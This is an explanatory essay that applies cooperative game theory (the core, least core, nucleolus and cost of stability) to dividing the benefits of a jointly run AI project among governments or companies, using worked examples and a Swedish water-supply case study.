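# The least core and the cost of stability for a shared AI project

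## What does it take to keep several principals inside one AI project?

The least core and the cost of stability are concepts from cooperative game theory, which deals with what groups can gain by acting together and how their members might divide the gains. Both apply to groups that earn the most by staying together but cannot divide their earnings in a way that satisfies every smaller group within them. An AI project that several governments or companies jointly own and run could end up in this position.

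Most shared AI projects exist only on paper. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and a group of allies to jointly fund and govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A more modest project has got further. Seven European states launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The states are considering reserving 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for it over five years. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have made a first commitment that they value at 800 million euros, partly in money and partly in computing time and engineering support. A consortium of the states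 is to be the laboratory's shareholder.

A principal leaves a project like this by withdrawing what it contributes. A government stops providing computing hours or money, a company recalls its engineers, and a hospital system or ministry withdraws its data. A few states could also stop chip deliveries, since the states that run export controls also control the supply of advanced chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Forethought lists similar threats that allies could use to get the United States to negotiate: withholding chips and the machines that make them, barring their citizens from American AI projects, closing their markets, or building a competing program, an "Airbus for AGI". The competing program matters most for what follows, because in game theory a group has reason to leave when its members could do better by pooling what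 they have withdrawn and building with fewer partners.

### Coalitions and what they are worth

A principal is a government, company or other party that shares control of the project and its benefits. A coalition is any group of one or more principals, and the grand coalition is all of them together. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the most that its members could obtain in total by acting on their own. The set of principals, N, and the function v fully describe the game, which leaves out who speaks first and who bargains well. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, notes that this description implicitly assumes the principals outside S cannot prevent S from getting v(S). This assumption is doubtful for rival AI projects, but the simple version is needed first.

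An invented example has three principals, A, B and C, with values in billions of dollars a year. Each alone is worth 0. A and B together are worth 90, A and C 80, B and C 60, and all three 100.

Assigning a value of zero to a principal on its own is harsh, though not absurd. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts the share of the world's supercomputing capacity in the United States and China at around 90%. It argues for pooling because catching up would probably cost more than any other country could afford. A few such countries together might build something valuable even if each of them alone would build nothing worth having.

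The example is superadditive, which means that merging never loses value. For any two coalitions S and T with no member in common,

$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T).$$

A and B make 90 as a pair and C makes 0 alone, so the three make 90 apart and 100 together. The other combinations also make at least as much merged as apart. *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, by Kaneko and Wooders, includes this condition in its definition of a game. The usual defence of it is that a merged group can always go on doing what its parts did separately. That defence might be weaker for an AI project. Forethought lists more bureaucracy and harder information security among the drawbacks of adding countries, and a partner who leaks the model could do the others more harm than good. The example leaves out such losses, so bringing in the third principal is always worthwhile or, in economic terms, full cooperation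 is efficient.

### Can money stand in for influence?

A single number for each coalition already presupposes a good deal. Peters (2015), in *Cooperative Games with Transferable Utility*, describes the number as a sum of money that the members can distribute in any way they like, negative payments included. This is the assumption of transferable utility. Kaneko and Wooders state it exactly. Let x be an outcome, for example a set of decisions about how to train and use an AI system, and let ξ be the money that principal i receives, or pays if ξ is negative. Utility is transferable if i's satisfaction has the form

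$$U_i(x, \xi) = u_i(x) + \xi.$$

The difference between u_i(x) and u_i(y) is then what i would pay to have x instead of y. The formula requires that some sum of money makes up for any change of outcome, and that this sum stays the same whether i is rich or poor. It doesn't require anyone to compare A's happiness with B's, though the term is commonly misread that way.

Transferable utility is easy to assume for revenue from an AI system, but harder to assume for influence. Forethought's list of major decisions for its project includes the constraints on the rules that the AI follows, when to deploy it, and whether to release the model's parameters. Transferable utility implies that some payment would fully compensate C for losing its say over all of these. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes reasoning that leads some governments to deny this: if whoever owns a frontier system has everyone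 else at their mercy, a country needs its own "however high the costs". Leicht disputes the premises, but if C were a government that believed them, no payment would compensate it, and A and C could no longer freely split the 80 they are worth together.

The assumption can also fail for poorer principals. Kaneko and Wooders defend it as an approximation when payments are small relative to the players' incomes. A few billion dollars a year is small for the United States but large for Luxembourg or most companies. A poorer principal may sell its influence at a price it would refuse if it were richer.

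The principals must also be free to make the payments, which Kaneko and Wooders treat as a separate assumption about the rules of the game. In their example, three people choose between x and y by majority vote. The first two value x at 10 each and y at nothing, while the third values x at nothing and y at 15. If payments are allowed, they can choose x, worth 20 in total, and divide the 20 in any way, such as 5, 5 and 10. If the rules forbid payments, only two results are possible: 10, 10 and 0, or 0, 0 and 15. If x and y are two versions of the rules for a shared AI, the members have many possible bargains when they can trade money for concessions on those rules, but only two possible results when they can't. Forethought's plan would allow some of this trade. Countries' votes would follow their equity, but companies could buy equity and draw profits without ever getting a vote.

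In the running example, the 100 includes influence at its money value. If a principal would not sell its influence at any price, the arithmetic below does not apply to that principal, and a payment calculated from it might not keep that principal in the project.

### Why no division of the 100 holds

Write x_A, x_B and x_C for what the principals receive, and x(S) for the total that goes to the members of S. The core is the set of divisions that hand out exactly v(N) and give every coalition at least its own value:

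$$x(N) = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad x(S) \ge v(S) \ \text{for every coalition } S.$$

According to Serrano, the economist Francis Edgeworth described the core in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. If a coalition S receives less than its value v(S), it can block the division. Its members can leave, produce v(S) by themselves, and share it so that each of them gains. This threat is credible because, as Peters explains, cooperative game theorists assume that the members of a coalition can make a binding agreement on how to split what they produce.

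An equal split of the 100 gives each principal about 33.3. A and B together get 66.7 but could make 90 on their own, so they leave. Suppose they take 45 each. C now has nothing, so it offers A 55 of the 80 that A and C can make, and keeps 25. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C 35 of the 60 that B and C can make. A, now alone, wins B back by offering 40 of the 90. This could go on indefinitely. At every step the three would produce more by reuniting, but any split of the 100 they agreed on would start the round again.

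To see that no cleverer split exists, write down what the three pairs require:

- x_A + x_B ≥ 90
- x_A + x_C ≥ 80
- x_B + x_C ≥ 60

Each principal appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them all gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 230. A stable division must therefore hand out at least 115, but the project produces only 100. The core is empty, even though the three produce the most by working together.

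This problem can't arise with only two principals. If A and B were the only parties, worth nothing apart and 90 together, every split that left neither below zero would be in the core. The problem requires a third party with whom each of the others could make a separate deal.

Shared projects outside AI can also give some members a reason to leave. *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) describes three private hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A machine that can serve two hospitals costs 5 million dollars, and one that can serve all three costs 9 million. Buying the large machine is cheaper than buying two small ones. But however the hospitals share the 9 million, some pair pays at least 6 million, and that pair would rather buy the small machine instead.

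### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Adding up the pair conditions worked because every principal appeared in the same number of them. Olga Bondareva (1963) and, independently, Shapley in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967) turned this method into a complete test for whether the core is empty.

The test uses balanced weights. Give each coalition S a weight λ_S that is zero or more, in such a way that for every principal the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to exactly 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such choice of weights, the weighted sum of the coalition values is no more than the value of the grand coalition:

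$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \lambda_S \, v(S) \le v(N) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S = 1 \ \text{for every } i \in N.$$

In the example, each pair gets a weight of one half and every other coalition gets zero. A, B and C each belong to two pairs, so the weights for each add up to 1. The weighted sum is half of 90 + 80 + 60, which is 115. That exceeds 100, so the core is empty.

Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as shares of time, so that each principal spends half its time in each of two pairs. This can't literally work with three principals, because any two pairs share a member and only one pair can meet at a time. Instead, imagine that each principal commits half its chips, money and staff to each of its two partnerships. If a pair working at half scale produces half its value, the three partnerships together produce 115, compared with 100 for the full project.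 This hypothetical arrangement measures how much the principals could collectively claim by citing the deals open to them elsewhere.

One half of the theorem takes a few lines to prove. Suppose a division x is in the core. Multiply each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) by the weight of S and add the results. Each principal's share appears on the left with weights that sum to 1, so the left side equals the total handed out, v(N). The right side is the weighted sum of the coalition values, which therefore cannot exceed v(N). The converse requires more theory. Bondareva used the duality theorem of linear programming, and Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones, as *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) recounts. By duality, the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the largest weighted sum that balanced weights can produce. If that sum is at most v(N), then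 v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition.

There are infinitely many ways to choose the weights, but nobody has to try them all. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) explains that a finite list of checks is enough, one for each minimal balanced collection. These are the sets of coalitions that can carry balanced weights and would lose that property if one dropped any coalition from them. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) refers to an algorithm that has produced the list for up to seven players. For three principals it is short. Apart from the grand coalition itself, which passes trivially, there are five collections:

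| Coalitions | Weight on each | Weighted sum of values | No more than 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | yes |
| AB, C | 1 | 90 | yes |
| AC, B | 1 | 80 | yes |
| BC, A | 1 | 60 | yes |
| AB, AC, BC | 1/2 | 115 | no |

The first four rows are ways of splitting the project into separate parts, and superadditivity guarantees that they pass. Only the overlapping pairs fail. A government that checked only whether the project beats every possible break-up would find that it does and miss the problem.

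To pass the last check, the full project would have to be worth 115, or the sum of the three pair values would have to fall from 230 to 200. A sponsor, meaning an outside party that wants the project to hold together, could raise the project's value by contributing the difference. In the hospital case, a mayor does this by contributing to the large machine. Bachrach and colleagues calculate that the contribution must be at least 1.5 million dollars, and they call this minimum the cost of stability. An exit penalty instead lowers the pair values by cutting what a breakaway pair can expect to keep. The principals might also do neither and live with some temptation to leave, because v(S) leaves out how slow and expensive it is to break up a working project. They would then want a division that keeps the strongest temptation as weak as possible. The least core is the set of all such divisions.

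## Which division of the benefits leaves the least reason to leave?

Under any division of the 100, some pair can gain by leaving, but the size of the gain depends on the division. The excess of a coalition S under a division x measures it:

$$e(S, x) = v(S) - x(S).$$

A coalition's excess is its value minus what its members receive. If the excess is positive, the members would gain that much in total by leaving, and if it is negative, they would lose that much. Under an equal split, the excess of A and B is 90 − 66.7, or 23.3, and that of B and C is 60 − 66.7, or −6.7. Some papers, including *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019), subtract the coalition's value from what its members receive, so coalitions with reason to leave have negative numbers.

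An equal split ignores what each principal contributes. The best-known rule that takes contributions into account is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the principals join the project one at a time and that each receives whatever its arrival adds. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of arrival. With n principals, principal i receives

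$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

where |S| is the number of members of S. Three principals can arrive in six orders. C adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 10 in the two where it comes last, 80 when it joins A alone and 60 when it joins B alone. The average is 160/6, or about 26.7. The same calculation gives A 41.7 and B 31.7.

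A and B together then receive 73.3, which is 16.7 less than they could make as a pair. The Shapley value rewards contributions, but nothing in its formula limits what a coalition could gain by leaving. A different division, (50, 30, 20), reduces the largest gain to 10:

| Division | A | B | C | Excess of AB | Excess of AC | Excess of BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | −6.7 |
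| Shapley value | 41.7 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Least core | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### The ε-cores and the least core

To find that last division, relax the conditions of the core by a fixed amount. The strong ε-core is the set of divisions in which no coalition has an excess above ε:

$$x(N) = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{for every coalition } S \ne N.$$

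The weak ε-core allows each coalition S an excess of ε per member, so it requires x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S|. Bachrach and colleagues trace both definitions to Shapley and Shubik (1966), *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*. That paper is about markets in which traders may prefer either of two bundles of goods to a mixture of them. Such preferences can leave the core empty, but Shapley and Shubik showed that with enough traders, the market still has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset.

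A large enough ε always leaves some division standing, and lowering it removes divisions. The least core is what remains at the smallest ε for which any division is left. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes the same set as the intersection of all non-empty ε-cores. A linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear conditions, finds it:

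$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimize } \ & \varepsilon \\ \text{subject to } \ & x(N) = v(N), \\ & x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S \ne \emptyset, N. \end{aligned}$$

In the running example, each pair now needs only its value minus ε. Adding the three pair conditions gives 2 × 100 ≥ 230 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 10. When ε is exactly 10, there is no slack, so A and B together must receive 80, A and C 70, and B and C 50. A receives the 50 that B and C don't get, and in the same way B receives 30 and C 20. No principal has reason to leave alone, since each would make nothing. The least core is therefore the single division (50, 30, 20).

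The weak least core, which minimizes the largest excess per departing member, gives the same division here. Only pairs limit ε, so an excess of 10 per pair is an excess of 5 per member. Across the three principals, this adds up to the 15 that the project lacks, and the subsidy calculation will start from that figure.

### When would a principal put up with a positive excess?

At (50, 30, 20) every pair could still gain 10 by leaving, so the division is stable only if pairs have some reason to pass up the 10. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) interprets ε as the smallest uniform tax on breakaway coalitions that would make a core exist. If leaving is already expensive enough, nobody has to levy the tax. A and B would need to find new chips, hire staff and train a new system, and if this cost the pair more than 10 a year, they would do better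 to stay.

The strong version treats the cost of leaving as fixed, like the cost of a new data centre, which a breakaway group needs only one of whether it has two members or five. If each departing government must also replace its own engineers, or damages its own reputation for keeping agreements, the cost grows with the number who leave and the weak version fits better.

The values in the example are yearly, but a group pays most of the costs of leaving only once. A one-off exit cost of 10 billion dollars would hardly deter A and B if leaving gained them 10 billion a year, because they would recover it within a year. If the gain were permanent, it would be worth 200 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate, so deterring them would take a far higher exit cost. If they expected their joint system to stay ahead for only three years, 30 billion would be enough.

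A principal might also doubt that the gain would last. If A and B left and took 55 and 35, C could restart the round of counter-offers by offering A 60, which would leave B with nothing. Unless A can credibly commit to the pair, B might reasonably prefer a safe 30 in the full project. A has much less to fear, because everyone wants it as a partner.

### When ε is negative and the least core leaves a choice

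The same linear program also works when the core is not empty. In one example, a one-pair game, A and B are worth 60 together, all three principals are worth 100, and every other coalition is worth 0. Any division that gives A and B at least 60 between them, and nobody less than zero, is in the core. The program then maximizes the smallest loss that any coalition would suffer by leaving.

C must receive at least 0 − ε, and A and B together at least 60 − ε. These two shares add up to 100, so 100 ≥ 60 − 2ε, and the smallest possible ε is −20. C then receives exactly 20 and the pair exactly 80, and each side would lose 20 by leaving. A and B can split the 80 in any way that gives each at least 20, so the least core contains every division from (20, 60, 20) to (60, 20, 20).

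Bachrach and colleagues require ε to be zero or more, because they compare it with a subsidy, which can't be negative. Under their definition, ε is 0 in the one-pair game and the least core is the whole core, including divisions that leave C with nothing. The restriction makes no difference in the running example or in any other game with an empty core.

### The nucleolus, step by step

David Schmeidler's nucleolus, introduced in 1969, settles which division to choose when the least core contains several. It minimizes the largest excess, then the next largest, and so on until only one division is left. In the one-pair game the steps are:

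1. Minimize the largest excess. This is the linear program above, which gives −20 and fixes C at 20 and the pair AB at 80.
2. Set aside the coalitions whose excess can no longer change, C and AB.
3. Minimize the largest excess among the coalitions that remain. For A and B alone the excesses are −x_A and −x_B. For AC and BC they are 20 lower, so they don't matter yet. The larger of −x_A and −x_B is smallest when A and B receive the same, 40 each.
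4. Stop, because only (40, 40, 20) is left.

In a larger game, steps 2 and 3 repeat. This can take long, because the number of coalitions doubles with every principal who joins.

The procedure always ends at a single division. Iñarra and colleagues prove this by supposing that two different divisions tie, with identical lists of excesses when sorted by size, and showing that the division halfway between them does better than both. For example, at one end of the segment, (20, 60, 20), coalitions C, AB and A each have an excess of −20. At the other end, (60, 20, 20), C, AB and B do. Halfway between, at (40, 40, 20), only C and AB are that close to leaving.

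*Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977) established that the nucleolus of a superadditive game always lies in the least core. In the running example, the least core has only one member, (50, 30, 20), so this division is also the nucleolus.

In 1971 Elon Kohlberg found a way to check whether a division is the nucleolus without solving any linear programs, using the balanced weights of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The check starts with a list of the coalitions that have the largest excess, then adds those with the next largest, and so on. The division is the nucleolus exactly when the list is balanced at every stage. At (50, 30, 20), the list begins with AB, AC and BC, which are balanced with a weight of one half each. At the Shapley value, it begins with AB alone. C belongs to no coalition on that list, so no weights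 can balance it, and moving a little money from C to A and B would lower the largest excess.

Iñarra and colleagues compare the nucleolus to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, with coalitions in place of people. A weakness of the nucleolus is that it gives every coalition the same consideration, whether or not its members would ever work together. In a shared AI project, two rival governments that could never cooperate alone would limit the division as much as two close allies, unless someone had already lowered the value assigned to the rivals' coalition to reflect this.

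### Sharing the cost of water in southern Sweden

Young and colleagues tried these rules on a real joint project, the water supply of 18 municipalities in Skåne, Sweden's southernmost region. They combined the municipalities into six groups, based on geography and existing pipes, and designed a system to meet the demand that planners in 1970 had forecast for 1980. They then estimated, for every possible coalition of the six, the lowest cost of supplying its members without the others. Working together would reduce the six groups' total cost from 108.61 million kronor to 83.82 million, a saving of 24.79 million.

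The study compared seven ways of sharing the 83.82 million. One charges members in proportion to population and another in proportion to demand. A third, the separable costs–remaining benefits method, was in use for reservoir projects in the United States. It charges each member the extra cost of including it last, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to what each would still save by taking part. The others are the Shapley value, the nucleolus and two variants of it. The per-capita nucleolus, which Young and colleagues call the weak nucleolus, follows the steps above but uses the excess per member. The proportional nucleolus uses the excess as a fraction of the coalition's value.

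The table gives each group's payment in millions of kronor, under the name of its main town:

| Method | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of going alone | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
| By demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 |
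| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
| Per-capita nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |

Both simple rules charge Malmö far more than it would pay alone, and the population rule also overcharges Helsingborg. These two groups have many inhabitants but also own the supply systems at the region's two main lakes, so they need the others least.

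The reservoir method and the Shapley value charge no group more than it would pay alone, but both give some groups a reason to leave together. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund, three neighbours, could supply themselves together for 27.26 million. The reservoir method charges them 29.80 million and the Shapley value 27.69 million, so they would do better to leave under either rule. The core of this game is not empty, so some other divisions give no coalition a reason to leave.

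All three versions of the nucleolus avoid this, since each picks a division in the core whenever one exists. The ordinary nucleolus works here much as it does in the one-pair game. The strongest threat to the joint system is a split into three parts: Ängelholm alone, Malmö with Trelleborg, and the three neighbours. Separate systems for these parts would cost 88.62 million in total, 4.80 million more than the joint system. The nucleolus gives each part a third of that difference, so each would lose 1.60 million by leaving.

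The municipalities chose to pay by population. By the study's estimates, this rule would charge Malmö 13.41 million more than it would cost to go alone. The municipalities were planning a bigger project, with an 80-kilometre tunnel from a lake outside the region, which the estimates leave out, so the figure does not show that Malmö knowingly accepted such a large excess. Young and colleagues are not surprised by the choice, because long-term forecasts of costs and demand were unreliable, while population figures are hard to dispute. Governments sharing an AI project would have even less evidence for estimating what each breakaway group could build, and they might settle on a crude rule for the same reason.

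### Paying less when the project costs more

The Swedish figures also illustrate the main objection to the nucleolus, which is that a participant's charge can fall when the project's total cost rises. Young and colleagues supposed that the joint system ran 4 million kronor over budget while the cost of every alternative stayed the same. Under the nucleolus, Kävlinge would then pay 4.51 million, down from 5.00 million. If the overrun were later eliminated, its charge would go back up to 5.00 million.

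Nimrod Megiddo had shown in 1974 that this could happen, with a nine-player game that Britvin and Tarashnina, in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*, reproduce. Its grand coalition is worth 12, and the nucleolus gives players 4, 5 and 6 a payoff of 2 each and the other six players 1 each. Twelve coalitions tie for the largest excess. When the value of the grand coalition rises to 13 and nothing else changes, the nucleolus lowers all twelve excesses equally, which means paying each of the twelve coalitions a third more in total. Player 6 loses through the way these coalitions overlap:

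- Players 1, 2 and 3 form one of the coalitions, so each receives 0.11 more.
- Player 4 forms a coalition with each of them in turn. Player 1 already brings 0.11 of the 0.33 that their pair needs, so player 4 receives the other 0.22. The same goes for player 5.
- Players 4, 5 and 6 form a coalition too. It needs 0.33 more, but players 4 and 5 already bring 0.44, so player 6 has to give up 0.11.

Player 6 ends with 1.89 out of a larger total. The game is odd because three separate trios could make 21 together and so have no reason to form the grand coalition. The Swedish case is better evidence. Even after the overrun, the joint system costs less than any way of breaking it up, and Kävlinge's bill still falls when the total cost rises.

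Game theorists call the missing property aggregate monotonicity. It requires that nobody receive less when the grand coalition becomes more valuable and no other coalition does. A violation would be especially awkward in an AI project because the partners would probably agree on a rule before they knew what the system could earn. A partner whose share fell as revenue grew would have reason to slow the work down or dispute the accounts. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, where the nucleolus would give each principal 3.3 more if the project were worth 110 instead of 100. But that isn't guaranteed when there are more partners with overlapping alliances.

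Britvin and Tarashnina cite a 2010 paper by Tauman and Zapechelnyuk that uses a four-person game to argue that monotonicity is too strong a requirement for some economic situations. The nucleolus might therefore still suit a project whose value is known and unlikely to change.

### Measuring the excess per member

The per-capita nucleolus does satisfy the requirement. The reason is easiest to see in the weak least core, from which it picks its division. Write y_i for x_i + ε, what principal i receives plus the permitted excess per member. The conditions x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S| then become

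$$y(S) \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \ne N, \qquad \text{where } y(N) = v(N) + n\varepsilon.$$

Making ε as small as possible now means making the total y(N) as small as possible. Since v(N) doesn't appear in any of the conditions on y, the best y is the same whatever the project turns out to be worth. In the running example it is (55, 35, 25), which totals 115. If the project is worth 100, each principal receives 5 less than this, and if it is worth 109, each receives 2 less. Every change in the project's value is shared equally, so nobody can lose from an improvement. Young and colleagues extend the argument to the per-capita nucleolus. In Sweden it would add 0.67 million kronor to every group's bill after the overrun, and Kävlinge's bill would rise from 3.94 million to 4.61 million.

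Measuring the loss from leaving per member also changes the division. In the one-pair game, the per-capita nucleolus gives A and B 43.3 each and C 13.3, while the ordinary nucleolus gives C 20. Under the per-capita division, C would lose 13.3 by leaving alone, and A and B would lose 26.7 by leaving together, which is also 13.3 each.

The per-capita nucleolus has a serious fault of its own when the core is empty. If a fourth principal, D, joins the running example and contributes nothing to any coalition, the ordinary nucleolus gives D nothing and leaves the other shares unchanged. The per-capita nucleolus gives the others 51.25, 31.25 and 21.25, a total of 103.75, and charges D the extra 3.75, so D would have no reason to sign. Young and colleagues note that the rule can move money to or from a member who contributes nothing, and that it can leave a member worse off than it would be alone.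 The partners could require that nobody receive less than their own value, but Young and colleagues point out that this would not stop the rule from paying members who contribute nothing.

Young and colleagues also question whether everyone should bear an equal share of an overrun when some gain far more from the project than others. The proportional nucleolus divides the overrun according to what each member saves by taking part. Kävlinge would pay 1.20 million of the extra 4 million kronor, and Ängelholm, which saves much less, would pay 0.25 million. This rule is also monotonic, and it is the one Young and colleagues come closest to recommending, though they conclude that no single method is best. In the running example it gives A 47.8, B 30.4 and C 21.7, which leaves every pair 13 percent short of its value. That would suit principals who expect the cost of leaving to grow with the size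 of what they would build elsewhere.

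## How is the smallest stabilizing subsidy calculated?

However the principals divide the 100 billion dollars a year, some pair could gain by leaving. A sponsor can prevent this by adding enough outside money. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that makes a stable division possible. In the running example, the sponsor would have to pay 15 billion dollars a year for as long as the pairs could make 90, 80 and 60 billion on their own.

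### A payment that depends on everyone staying

Write Δ for the subsidy. The sponsor pays it to the grand coalition as a whole, and the members divide it among themselves however they like. If anyone leaves, the sponsor pays nothing. The subsidy therefore changes only one number in the game:

$$v'(N) = v(N) + \Delta, \qquad v'(S) = v(S) \ \text{for every } S \ne N.$$

The cost of stability is the smallest Δ, zero or more, for which this new game has a non-empty core.

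Without the condition, the subsidy would not stop A and B from leaving. Suppose the sponsor gave each principal 5 a year whether or not it stayed. At the least-core division (50, 30, 20), A and B would have 90 between them if they stayed and 100 if they left, so they would still gain 10 by leaving. If the sponsor instead pays the 15 only when all three stay, A and B have 90 either way. The condition is hard on C, which loses its share of the subsidy if A and B leave, even though it has no say in their decision.

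This is the additive form of the cost of stability. The multiplicative form is the total after the subsidy divided by the total before it:

$$\frac{v(N) + \Delta}{v(N)} = \frac{115}{100} = 1.15.$$

The ratio is the same in dollars and in euros, which makes it convenient for comparing projects of different sizes.

Bejan and Gómez (2009), in *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games*, independently arrived at the same idea. They also raise the value of the grand coalition until the core is non-empty, but in their version a regulator finances the subsidy by taxing the principals. A tax of 5 on each would raise the 15. The regulator would also have to tax principals who leave, because otherwise A and B would together keep 90 by leaving but only 80 after tax by staying. A government could probably tax companies this way, but it could hardly tax other governments.

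Gómez (2003) had earlier described the calculation as a loan in *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept*. The principals borrow enough to make a stable division possible, choose one, and repay the loan in proportion to what each receives. In the running example they would borrow 15, agree on (55, 35, 25), and have (47.8, 30.4, 21.7) left after repaying. The proportional nucleolus gives the same division, and every pair still receives less than its value. So a loan keeps the principals together only if those who leave still owe their share of it. An outside sponsor doesn't need to collect from those who leave, because it can stop paying the subsidy.

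### The linear program and its dual

The program for the least core keeps the total at 100 and relaxes what each coalition must receive. The program for the cost of stability does the opposite:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimize } \ & \Delta \\ \text{subject to } \ & x(N) = v(N) + \Delta, \\ & x(S) \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \ne \emptyset, N, \\ & \Delta \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

In the running example, the pair conditions require a total of at least 115, so Δ must be at least 15. When Δ is exactly 15, each pair must receive exactly its value, so each principal gets 115 minus the value of the other two. That gives 55 to A, 35 to B and 25 to C. No principal would leave to get 0 alone, so (55, 35, 25) is stable, and it is the only stable way to divide 115.

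At these payments every pair is indifferent between staying and leaving. A sponsor that wanted a margin for error could pay 18 instead. The principals could then take 56, 36 and 26, and each pair would lose 2 by leaving.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose best value equals that of the first. Here the dual puts a weight λ_S on each coalition:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximize } \ & \sum_{S \subseteq N} \lambda_S\, v(S) \\ \text{subject to } \ & \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i \in N, \\ & \lambda_S \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } S. \end{aligned}$$

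The optimal value of the dual linear program is the smallest total that satisfies every coalition, and subtracting v(N) from it gives the subsidy. The program uses the weights of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, except that the weights on the coalitions containing a principal may add up to less than 1. This difference doesn't matter, because any unused weight can go on the coalition containing only that principal, which is worth at least 0. A weight of one half on each pair gives 115. The division (55, 35, 25) satisfies every coalition with that total, and the weights prove that no smaller total can. A sponsor who suspects that the principals are asking for too much can check both the division and the weights by hand.

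If the weights had to be 0 or 1, each choice of weights would divide the principals into separate groups, and the best division would be the full project, worth 100. Fractional weights raise the maximum to 115. Bousquet, Li and Vetta (2015) point out in *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* that the ratio of these two values, 115/100, is the multiplicative cost of stability.

A sponsor can also use the weights to work out how the subsidy will change if the values change. Raising one pair's value by 1 raises the subsidy by one half, and raising the full project's value by 1 lowers it by 1. Suppose someone releases a free AI model that adds 10 to what every coalition can earn, including the full project. The gains of the three pairs raise the subsidy by 15 and the project's own gain lowers it by 10, so keeping the principals together takes a subsidy of 20 instead of 15, even though they are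 all better off. Bachrach and colleagues warn in their longer 2018 paper that adding a constant to every coalition's value can change the cost of stability in ways that are hard to predict.

With three principals the calculation can be done by hand, but with twenty there are more than a million coalitions. In the 2009 paper, Bachrach and colleagues show that a computer can still solve the program quickly if, for any proposed division, it can quickly find the coalition with the largest excess. But no known method quickly calculates the exact cost of stability for every weighted voting game, in which each member has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. An approximate method can get as close to the exact figure as the sponsor likes. Most of the AI projects that governments have discussed would have few enough principals for the exact calculation, and the sponsor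 would find it harder to learn what each coalition is worth than to do the calculation.

### How the subsidy relates to the least core

The subsidy of 15 is exactly three times 5, the smallest excess per member in the weak least core. The same relation holds for any number of principals, n. If a division leaves no coalition with an excess above ε per member, paying every principal ε more satisfies every coalition, so a subsidy of nε is enough. The argument also works backwards. Start from any stable payments that use a subsidy Δ, and take Δ/n away from every principal. What remains is a division of v(N) in which no coalition has an excess above Δ/n per member. The smallest subsidy is therefore n times the smallest ε:

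$$\text{cost of stability} = n \times \varepsilon_{\text{weak}} = 3 \times 5 = 15.$$

Adding 5 to each share of the least-core division (50, 30, 20) gives the stable payments (55, 35, 25). Bachrach and colleagues credit this result to Bejan and Gómez. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023) proves it for members who share a cost and shows that several other ways of relaxing the core give the same number.

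The formula can fail if the principals refuse negative shares. For example, the fourth principal, D, contributes nothing to any coalition. With D included, the excess in the weak least core is 3.75 per member, and D's share is −3.75. The formula still gives a subsidy of 4 × 3.75 = 15, which brings D's share up to 0. But if no share may be negative, the smallest possible excess per member goes back up to 5. The formula then gives 4 × 5 = 20, although a subsidy of 15 is still enough.

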